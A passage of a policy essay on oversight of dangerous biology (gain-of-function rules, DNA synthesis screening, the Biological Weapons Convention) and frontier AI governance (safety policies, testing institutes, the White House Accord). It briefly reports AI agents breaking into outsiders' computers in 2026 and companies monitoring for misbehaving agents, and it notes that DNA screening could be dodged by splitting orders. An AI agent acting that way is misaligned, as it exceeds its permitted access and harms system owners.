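A sceptic could say that these scientists gave up little. Focus.ua's *Зеркальная жизнь — очень плохая идея* reports that no research group is known to be trying to create a mirror organism. In the warning model, scientists face only a small penalty for raising the alarm when few colleagues would lose anything if people believed it. If this explains the restraint, researchers will probably accept only weaker limits on work that more of them depend on.

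The bird flu dispute fits that prediction. Flu virology was an established field with grants, laboratories and trained staff, and its members agreed only to a temporary pause, after outsiders had objected. Asilomar fits less well, because few careers depended on gene-splicing in 1974 and its pioneers still paused only for months. But they expected great rewards, and in 1976 Boyer helped to found Genentech, one of the first companies to sell the technology's products. Scientists' willingness to restrain their research may therefore depend more on the careers they expect than on the ones they already have.

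The scientists may instead have weighed risks against benefits. Gene-splicing promised new medicines, and containment could plausibly make it safe. Mirror bacteria offer few benefits that chemists could not obtain by other means, and no containment would be reliable enough given the potential harm. A scientist with no career to protect would therefore also have treated the two differently. Both explanations also fit the boundary that Adamala and colleagues drew. It spares the mirror-molecule research that people already do for a living, but mirror molecules are also much less dangerous than mirror bacteria because they cannot reproduce.

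Limits on mirror ribosome research would better test whether scientists' willingness to accept restraint depends on how many careers are at stake. Cells use ribosomes to assemble proteins, and some chemists are trying to build a mirror version because it could make mirror drugs cheaply. It would also remove one of the hardest obstacles to making a mirror cell. Under such limits, these chemists would lose projects and grants. If they accepted the limits as readily as researchers in neighbouring fields, the number of careers at stake would look much less important. If they objected while researchers in neighbouring fields approved, self-interest would be a stronger explanation, but their arguments would still need checking because they may also know best how far a mirror ribosome is from a living cell.

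## Government rules for dangerous biology and synthetic DNA

The virologists who paused their bird flu experiments in 2012 also decided when to resume them. A government can take that decision away from scientists by withholding money, inspecting laboratories or prosecuting people who break the rules. If governments do this well, the fourth premise of the neglect thesis, that no institution corrects professionals' incentives, is false for dangerous biology. The United States offers the most evidence because it pays for much of the world's research on pathogens and has written four sets of rules since 2014.

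### When the funder judges the danger

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Congress's auditor, the GAO, points out that HHS and its agencies both fund and conduct research on pathogens. Since 2014, NIH officials have also decided which of the agency's own projects were dangerous enough for someone else to examine.

An official who refers a project for review delays work that her colleagues chose to support, and she may imply that they were wrong to fund similar experiments before. If she lets it through, she will probably never hear about it again. She is much like the regulator in Leaver's model, who avoids the mistakes that somebody will complain about. But she also understands the science better than most outsiders do, and giving her job to another agency would lose some of that expertise.

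The White House announced the first of the four sets of rules in October 2014, three months after the CDC disclosed its accidents with anthrax and bird flu. It paused federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS (a related respiratory virus) more dangerous. The timing fits the prediction that overseers become strict just after an accident. The pause halted 21 projects, but NIH later exempted 10 of them. The other 11 are evidence against the fourth premise, because the government stopped experiments that the researchers wanted to continue. Critics have long complained that neither the pause nor the rules that followed it restricted the most dangerous work (Reason, 2025).

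One project that continued was a plan by EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to study hybrid bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, obtained the messages of the NIH scientists who vetted the plan in 2016. Its article *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that the scientists discussed their concerns privately, relied on assumptions and did not investigate further. NIH let the work proceed on condition that the researchers stop and notify the agency if any hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus.

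NIH later said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. A progress report due in 2019 arrived in 2021, and the HHS inspector general found that NIH had not monitored the grant effectively. The viruses described in these reports were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have caused the pandemic, so this criticism of NIH does not depend on how the pandemic began. NIH had the authority to set a condition and the expertise to interpret the results, but its staff neglected the risk by failing for so long to pursue an overdue report on these experiments.

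### Three projects in five years

In December 2017, HHS replaced the pause with a framework for reviewing individual proposals. NIH or another funding agency first decided whether a proposal could reasonably be expected to involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, meaning a microbe that someone had made more dangerous and that was likely to spread widely among people and make them very ill. If so, the agency sent the proposal to an HHS committee. Vaccine development and the monitoring of natural outbreaks were exempt.

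Only three projects had reached the committee by January 2023, when the GAO reported on the framework. The GAO found that HHS had given funding agencies no standard for what researchers could "reasonably" anticipate, so officials could apply the rule differently. Three projects in five years is suspiciously few, but it does not prove that NIH was hiding dangerous work, because few proposals may have qualified. An independent panel could check whether that was the case by rereading a sample of the proposals that NIH did not refer.

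A dispute in 2022 shows how easily an experiment could miss the first step. Researchers at Boston University combined the surface protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80% of infected mice, while the early strain killed all of them and Omicron killed none. An NIH official said her institute had not known about the experiment. The university replied that it had not needed NIH's approval, because NIH grants had paid only for some of the tools and techniques.

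The framework's main weaknesses were a lack of independence and information. HHS could refuse funding and call on expert reviewers, but the reviewers saw only what a funding agency chose to send them.

### The 2024 policy and the order that replaced it

A US policy published in May 2024 would have required researchers to check their work against a longer list of microbes and experiments, and their institutions to confirm the result. The riskiest proposals would still have gone to the funder's parent department. Wolinetz (2024), a former head of science policy at NIH, told a Senate committee that the American system was imperfect but arguably the most rigorous in the world. She was not a neutral judge, since she had helped to run it, but few countries had comparable rules for research that could be misused.

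Nobody found out whether the 2024 policy would have worked, because the day before it was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a replacement policy. The Congressional Research Service (2025) said it was unclear whether the older rules still applied in the meantime.

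The replacement was due on 2 September 2025 and came 321 days late. The president had ordered it himself, so a lack of authority cannot explain the delay. Limited staff may partly explain it, since Gerald Parker, who led the White House's biosecurity work, had resigned that July. The suspension stayed in force throughout, so the delay probably harmed researchers with paused projects more than it endangered the public.

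### What the July 2026 policy bans

The new United States Government policy is dated 20 July 2026, and NIH announced it on 28 July. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines by two tests. The research must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
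- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that is extinct or that health authorities have eradicated

The outcome must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". These include economic and environmental damage, so an experiment that made a crop fungus resistant to fungicide could qualify if it threatened a country's exports. By contrast, GAO (2026) counts only changes to a microorganism that could increase illness or death in humans. The wider definition protects farmers, but it also gives reviewers more work unrelated to catastrophes.

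A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that might produce one of these outcomes. An agency can fund it only after a review meant to ensure that it will not cross into the prohibited category. The policy sets no threshold for a "substantial" risk, so a virologist who is unsure which category her work falls in may have to either abandon a useful experiment or submit one that her funder is forbidden to support.

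The policy defines an experiment as having the "potential" for an outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". It excludes outcomes that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely", which could exempt some catastrophic tail risks. Suppose an experiment has a 1% chance of producing a virus that could kill 10 million people. If a laboratory holding such a virus had a 1 in 500 chance of an infection each year, and each infection had a 20% chance of starting a pandemic, the expected toll would be 4,000 deaths a year. Multiplying by the 1% chance that the experiment produces the virus leaves 40 expected deaths a year, which is a lot for one laboratory. But experts might call a 1% chance highly unlikely and exempt the experiment. Some exclusion is necessary, because almost any work with microbes could conceivably go wrong and reviewers cannot examine all of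 it, but a better one would also account for how many people might die.

### Who certifies the research

The scientist in charge first judges whether her work may fall within the rules and confirms her judgement in writing. Her institution then certifies that the application is accurate, and the funding agency checks the declaration. If she thinks the work may fall within the rules, she and a review panel at her institution must analyse its risks and benefits. If the agency is considering funding the work, she and the panel must also write a plan for preventing dangerous results. A scientist who unexpectedly produces a dangerous result must stop at once and notify her institution and funder within 24 hours.

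A scientist who falsely declares that her work falls outside the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and her institution may also be punished. Whether this is enough to keep people honest depends on how many declarations the review board audits. Suppose it audits 25%, the most the policy allows, and detects half of the false ones it examines. A scientist who lies then has a 12.5% chance of losing five years of funding, an average loss of 7.5 months. Telling the truth would mean waiting about three months for a decision, so honesty is the better choice. If the board audits only 5%, the average loss from lying falls to 1.5 months, and lying becomes the better choice. The two choices are equal at an audit rate of 10%. This calculation leaves out conscience, other penalties and the chance that the board would reject the project, but it shows that even a severe penalty can fail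 to deter lying if the board audits too few declarations.

### How independent the review board is

HHS describes the board on its website as a public-facing, "independent third-party review body" that will evaluate research impartially (United States Government), but under the policy, the agencies that fund the research set up the board, and the funder makes the final decision. The board's members are officials and experts in subjects such as microbiology, ethics and law enforcement. They must have no conflicts of interest, but nothing in the policy prevents them from working for a funding agency. The board must publish a yearly report on its recommendations.

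Press coverage has also caused confusion about AI oversight. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) refers to a new oversight body that will review the use of AI in biology. This is a separate group of officials whom the White House science office will convene to monitor the subject. The policy does not restrict purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country or organisation that the government considers a concern.

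The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Risky Research Review Act* would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board as an independent agency, with nine members appointed by the president. Funders could not support high-risk research without its approval. The board would have less reason to protect NIH's past decisions, though a president could still appoint people who share his views on the research. The July policy improves on the 2017 framework because one board now serves every agency and can audit cases that funders did not refer, but it only partly removes the conflict between funding research and judging it.

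### Privately funded research

The ban follows federal money, so what happens to an experiment depends on who pays for it and where it takes place:

| Who pays, and where | What the July 2026 policy requires |
|---|---|
| Federal government, anywhere | No funding if dangerous; board review if potentially dangerous |
| Private funder, at an institution that receives federal life sciences money | The institution must look for such research and report it to its main federal funder every year |
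| Private funder, at an institution that receives no federal money | Nothing, though the government encourages similar oversight and may consider its absence in later funding decisions |

A company that funds its own flu experiments and never seeks a federal grant could therefore continue them. Separate laws control who may possess certain listed pathogens and toxins, but a scientist can make an unlisted microbe more dangerous. The July policy acknowledges this gap in the government's authority. Executive Order 14292 had directed officials to plan for privately funded research, and the policy leaves that task to a working group of agencies.

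### Whether the rules took effect in November

Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gave mid-November as the policy's effective date. The review board was due by 18 October, 90 days after the policy's date, and agencies' guidance by 17 November, 120 days after it. Another passage in the policy gives agencies 180 days, until 16 January 2027.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that paused projects cannot go to review until both the guidance and the board exist. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes for its researchers, still advised them to watch for the guidance. The list included other NIH notices from 13 and 16 November, so it would probably have mentioned the guidance if NIH had released it. The new review system therefore seems not to have started on time.

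The ban is in effect because the 2025 suspension continues until the new system is ready. Delays by officials will therefore hold up research instead of letting dangerous experiments through. This is a sensible default for a catastrophic risk, but it leaves officials under little pressure to finish the system, except from the scientists who are waiting.

### The arguments for and against the ban

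Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, argues that such experiments can endanger American lives and national security. He directs NIH, which once defended this research, and wants to stop the most dangerous kind. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy's broad wording because no list of microbes could cover everything researchers might create. He also approves of making the lead scientist responsible and notes that most of the seven outcomes resemble categories in the National Academies' 2004 Fink Report. His essay appeared on the website of Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against risky virology.

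The American Society for Microbiology, the field's main professional body in the United States, has long accepted oversight of the riskiest experiments. It objects to definitions so broad that they also cover routine work on vaccines, treatments and drug resistance. For example, microbiologists often grow bacteria alongside an antibiotic to learn how resistance develops, work that could meet the first of the policy's two tests. The second test should exclude most such work, but scientists have to make that judgement under threat of losing their funding. Other experts told Infection Control Today that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

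Microbiologists have a professional interest in looser rules, but they may still be right that the definition is too broad. The board's first year of decisions will be a better test of that claim than their motives. They will have been right if most of the proposals it receives concern ordinary drug resistance or animal vaccines, and too pessimistic if most are for experiments like Fouchier's.

### How DNA suppliers check an order

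Scientists often order DNA from specialist companies, which assemble it chemically from a file that the customer sends. A supplier can therefore stop a dangerous order even when no government agency knows about the experiment. Screening usually has four steps:

1. The supplier checks who the customer is and whether the organisation is genuine.
2. Software compares the order with known sequences from dangerous microbes and toxins.
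3. If there is a match, an expert considers whether it matters, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones.
4. If the concern remains, the supplier asks what the DNA is for and then fills the order, refuses it or reports it.

False alarms make screening synthetic DNA orders expensive. If 1 order in 100,000 were malicious, and the software flagged it along with 1% of the harmless orders, staff would have to investigate about 1,000 harmless orders to find it.

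Companies and other private bodies began this work before governments did. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 and describe the later rules as a series of reactive steps. The largest companies formed a consortium with a common procedure, but Gammack, who runs a DNA company, complains in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that it still depends on trust. Screening costs money and delays orders, he points out, so a supplier that skips it may win the customer. Two companies that would both prefer to carry out safety tests face the same problem. This explains why suppliers are asking for regulation that would bind their competitors too.

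In June 2026, scientists, technologists, former White House officials and the heads of three leading AI companies signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which called for compulsory screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) supports legal requirements but lists regulatory capture among the challenges. For instance, large suppliers might press for paperwork requirements that small rivals cannot afford to meet.

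### The November 2026 policy

The American government first made screening of synthetic DNA orders a condition of research funding in a 2024 framework. The initial standard required suppliers to check each stretch of 200 letters in an order, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). A stricter standard, due on 13 October 2026, would require them to look for sequences with dangerous functions, even if those sequences did not resemble anything on a government list. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported eleven days before that date that the promised guidance had still not appeared.

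Executive Order 14292 had also required a replacement for this framework by August 2025. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks, sets out the main requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

Scientists with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. To gain approval, a supplier must verify its customers, screen every order of 50 letters or more, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The same rule applies to benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A new machine must not run any job that approved software has not authorised, apart from limited use offline. NIH has told its grant-holders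 to comply by 13 July 2027 for DNA (250 days after the policy's release) and by 11 October 2027 for the machines (340 days after). NIH's older requirements remain in force until then.

王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, collects several experts' reactions from a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed it, but warned that someone could try to get around the 50-letter threshold by splitting an order. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter microbes without ordering DNA. She wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would help in a pandemic whatever its cause.

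The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to have federal funding, so the policy protects the public mainly by changing how suppliers treat customers it does not cover.

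Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80% screened and 90% of those caught a particular dangerous order. A supplier chosen at random would stop it 72% of the time, but someone who tried three suppliers would have a 63% chance of finding one that filled it. Reporting refused orders would greatly reduce that chance, because the FBI could visit the buyer before a second attempt. Keeping secret which suppliers are lax, which is one of Monrad and colleagues' goals, would also help.

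Congress could make screening mandatory for all gene synthesis providers. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to do this, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. A separate bill was before the House. Neither had passed by mid-November, when NTI urged Congress to combine them and pass the result early in 2027.

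### NIST's unfunded duties

The new policy gives most of the technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency best known for measurement standards. NIST must write the screening standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, approve the software and test suppliers with simulated attacks. These duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Endy told *Science* that NIST had a lot to do in a short time, with uncertain funding.

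NIST is well suited to this work because it has relevant expertise and does not sell DNA or fund the experiments. But after July 2027, scientists can buy only from approved suppliers, which must use software that NIST has verified. If NIST is late, federal officials will have to postpone the rule, approve suppliers without proper tests, or stop thousands of laboratories from buying ordinary DNA. Postponement seems most likely, because few people would notice it, while scientists would complain immediately if they could not buy DNA.

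For federally funded buyers, the biggest remaining weakness is a lack of resources, while for everyone else it is a lack of legal authority, which only Congress can grant. There was always a commercial incentive to skip screening, and it mattered because no law required screening.

### British and European rules

British rules on genetically modified microbes apply regardless of who funds the work. A laboratory must assess the risk of its work and assign it to one of four classes. Work in the two highest-risk classes cannot start without the consent of the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator. European Union law requires member states to run similar systems. A private company in Britain or France therefore cannot avoid review of such an experiment by refusing public money, as it could in the United States. But these rules mainly address infection and escape,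 so they do less to stop someone from misusing published results.

Britain also had a regulator with conflicting roles, and changed this only after an accident. In August 2007, the foot-and-mouth virus, which is ruinous for farmers but rarely infects people, escaped from a research and vaccine site at Pirbright in Surrey and infected cattle nearby. Investigators thought it had probably leaked from old drains, which the organisations on the site had not repaired, partly because they disagreed about who should pay. The environment and farming ministry licensed and inspected the site but was also a major customer for its research. A review by Bill Callaghan, a former chair of the Health and Safety Commission, recommended giving the inspections to the Health and Safety Executive, and the government did so.

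The ministry already had the authority to demand repairs at Pirbright, but it was not independent enough of the laboratory, and nobody had agreed to pay for them. The reform is evidence that a government can correct the conflict between funding a laboratory and inspecting it by moving the inspectors to another agency. The United States has not done this with NIH.

Britain has relied on voluntary guidance for synthetic DNA. The guidance, published in October 2024, asked suppliers to screen orders and customers, and asked buyers to choose suppliers that do. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed legal duties for suppliers throughout the EU as part of a Biotech Act. These duties would also cover private buyers, but the European Parliament and the member states must approve them first.

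National rules also don't cover suppliers in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers in China, and recommends that the two governments discuss screening in their talks on AI. Hopkins suggests that foreign companies may adopt American standards to keep selling to American laboratories. This incentive would be strongest for large exporters and would barely affect suppliers with only local customers.

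### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Nearly 190 countries have joined, but none has to admit international inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people.

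The convention has no verification body. Its permanent staff, the Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, began with three people in 2006, and member states agreed to add a fourth in 2022. The unit organises meetings, helps governments write national laws and collects countries' voluntary declarations about their laboratories. Four people are too few to inspect the world's laboratories, even if governments invited them to. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants under a separate treaty, has about 500 staff.

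A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made such a complaint in 2022, with allegations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an inquiry; three members voted against and ten abstained. Most governments considered the allegations baseless, but a permanent member could also veto an investigation into a well-founded complaint against itself.

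Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would probably not catch cheating and might expose companies' trade secrets. The first objection has some force, because vaccine factories and weapons factories use much of the same equipment, and a small weapons laboratory needs little space. Supporters replied that even imperfect inspections would make cheating riskier and give governments a way to answer false accusations. The rejection was a considered decision rather than neglect, although the officials who made it also had American secrets and companies to protect.

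The convention's main weakness is therefore its lack of authority, and more staff would achieve little without a right to inspect. The member states created both the lack of authority and the staff shortage, since they set the staff's powers and budget. Each government would like to inspect its rivals but has reasons to keep foreign inspectors out of its own laboratories.

In December 2022, member states of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to consider verification, compliance and other ways to strengthen the treaty. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but it missed that date. Decisions require consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system, without explaining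 how it would work. The working group's mandate runs until the next review conference, which member states must hold by the end of 2027.

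## Who can oversee frontier AI, and what 2026 tested

Some of the bodies that oversee frontier AI have far more money and expertise than the Biological Weapons Convention's tiny staff, and one has strong legal powers, but AI companies still write the most detailed rules on dangerous models. These rules and overseers faced their first serious test in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into outsiders' computers.

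### From a capability test to a safeguard

A frontier safety policy is an AI company's published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare this kind of preparation to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. For biological weapons, the process might go like this:

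1. The company names the harm it fears, such as a person with little training making a known virus.
2. It sets a threshold, such as a model that would give that person substantial help.
3. Its staff test each new model with safe substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory problems.
4. A named executive or committee decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.
5. If it has, the company withholds the model until the safeguards are ready. These could include filters that block dangerous answers, monitoring for suspicious users and better protection against theft of the model.

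Oversight depends heavily on the tests. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of scoring below the threshold on each of two tests. If the errors are independent, both tests will miss the danger 4% of the time. But if staff have not found the best way to instruct the model, both tests may miss the danger for the same reason, and the second test then adds little.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind specify who makes decisions and include firm commitments to withhold models that lack the required safeguards. California's SB 53 gives such commitments some legal force, because it has required large developers to follow their published policies since January 2026. A developer can still loosen its own policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, whereas the owner of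 a nuclear plant cannot change its licence this way.

Mengesha mainly criticizes the policies for covering too little of what companies, cloud providers and governments would do together if prevention failed. He blames incentives, because a company that keeps staff on standby or agrees in advance to restrict a model pays for a benefit everybody shares. Managers also resist fixed triggers because vagueness leaves them room to bargain with regulators and react to rivals. He proposes a public registry where companies and agencies would file their plans for particular emergencies, so that they could find the gaps beforehand.

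### Anthropic's promise to pause

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mengesha notes that the earlier policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without them.

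The argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone gives the lead to less careful ones. Whether this argument holds depends on how its rivals would respond. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 4% if the careful company carries on, 5% if it pauses alone and 2% if its pause persuades the others to pause too. Pausing then lowers the risk only if the others are more than one-third likely to follow. A company that would lose billions by pausing has a strong motive to estimate that likelihood as lower.

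Anthropic's policy change is good evidence that competition weakens voluntary commitments. A promise to stop is harder to keep when customers could switch to a rival next month than when dangerous models are years away. Anthropic did not neglect the risk, because it had considered the question and gave reasons for the change.

If all the leading companies promised to pause together, none would have to fear stopping alone, but such an agreement carries legal risks. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, mentions that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits against AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development.

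### Testing institutes without legal powers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces it to a 2023 meeting between then prime minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In October 2026, the government gave AISI an extra £120 million, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Reid's *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (2026) describes AISI as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most advanced models.

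AISI has expertise and resources, but no law requires a company to show it a model or to delay a release because of what it finds. AISI has some leverage because a company that stopped cooperating would attract bad publicity. That leverage would be weakest when the company most wanted to hide something, because a bad test result could damage the company more than refusing to be tested.

The American equivalent, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), also lacks these powers and has much less money. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the Trump administration adopted the term "super intelligence". La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story, gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a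 day to search its own records for misbehaving agents, a rate that would use up CAISSI's annual budget in about 20 days.

CAISI also lacks a permanent leader. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent body, NIST, now runs it in addition to overseeing NIST's new duties on DNA screening.

The centre has stopped publishing its research on the safety of new models, and in August Congress began asking why. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that CAISSI's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre attention and money. Both could happen, and while the reports remain unpublished, outsiders cannot check whether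 anyone has changed them.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more funding and support. This suggests that the company accepts some scrutiny, though it might prefer a friendly federal tester to stricter state laws.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to create a framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licences or approvals. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a White House meeting in August at which officials discussed the rules with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that officials had finished the framework by September but had not released it. Outsiders cannot tell how demanding the general rules are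 until they are published, though officials may have good reasons to keep particular tests secret.

Congress is considering several remedies. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. A bill introduced on 10 November would go further by requiring reviews before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would submit their models to the National Security Agency (NSA), which would have 30 days to examine them and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to adopt the NSA's recommendations before deploying their models.

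If the NSA missed its deadline, however, the company could release the model anyway. Under the American suspension of dangerous pathogen research, by contrast, projects stay paused until officials are ready to review them. The bill would protect companies from slow officials, but it would make a staff shortage at the NSA a danger to the public. The agency would also be under pressure to rush approvals near the deadline, as the FDA apparently did with drugs.

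### Laws in Europe, America and China

The European Union's AI Office has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model's sale in the EU. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

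Many companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the law. Zhang and colleagues explain that the code requires them to define tiers of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and to estimate when their models might pass the highest. Companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a severe disruption of vital infrastructure within two. A report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, so companies have less to lose by reporting honestly. Those that do not sign the code must show in other ways that they comply with the law.

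California's SB 53 requires developers to warn the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. Both laws require large developers to publish their safety policies. Illinois has added compulsory safety audits, and California passed laws in October to check the credentials of AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring.

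SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual sales takes in every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million, or about 11 days of sales. Even that may cost the company less than losing the lead in an important market, although an order to withdraw the model would cost much more than the fine.

| Overseer | What it can learn | What it can enforce |
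|---|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | Whatever companies agree to show it | Nothing |
| CAISSI (United States) | Whatever companies agree to show it | Nothing |
| AI Office (European Union) | Documents and access to models, on demand | Safety measures, limits on sale, fines |
| California | Published policies and incident reports | Civil penalties |
| New York, from January 2027 | Published policies and incident reports | Civil penalties |

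Legal authority does little to prevent catastrophes if lawmakers direct it at other problems. Since 2023, China has required developers of many public chatbots to register them and pass a security assessment before release, a stronger power than any American agency has. But Zhang and colleagues find that these assessments mostly concern content and ordinary security, and recommend adding tests for catastrophic risks and making frontier safety policies compulsory.

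### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of directors supervise all of this. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

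The Accord is voluntary and says only that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or set a single way of testing. An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own directors, and the four commitments do not mention sharing them with the government or the public.

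Still, a written report to directors makes it harder for them to later deny knowing about a danger. It could serve as evidence in court and would help an investigator tell neglect from ignorance. The Accord therefore does much more to improve the information available inside companies than to increase the authority of anyone outside them.

On 4 October, Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its report on the technology's risks and opportunities is due after 120 days, on 1 February 2027. Trump has also told the force to keep America the world leader in the technology, so it has the same conflict between promoting a technology and restraining it that the old Atomic Energy Commission had.

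### Biological safeguards adopted before any proven harm

In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a biological threshold. A month later, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said that the company's upcoming models would probably reach the "High" level of its policy and that it was already adding protections. OpenAI considered it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how much protection was enough. By then, nobody had shown that a chatbot had helped anyone make a biological weapon.

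The trial of 153 novices later found that mid-2025 models did not significantly help them complete its laboratory tasks. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, add that novices with AI made modest gains on intermediate steps. They also describe two earlier experiments. In a test of 100 people, OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave at most a small, statistically insignificant benefit, and RAND found that AI made no significant difference to the quality of attack plans.

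A sceptic could argue that the companies acted too soon and should relax their rules until a laboratory trial finds an effect. Filters for dangerous questions also block some legitimate ones, so a vaccine researcher may lose time or turn to a worse tool. Written tests had made the models look dangerous, but on this view the hard part of the work is practical skill, which people learn in the laboratory.

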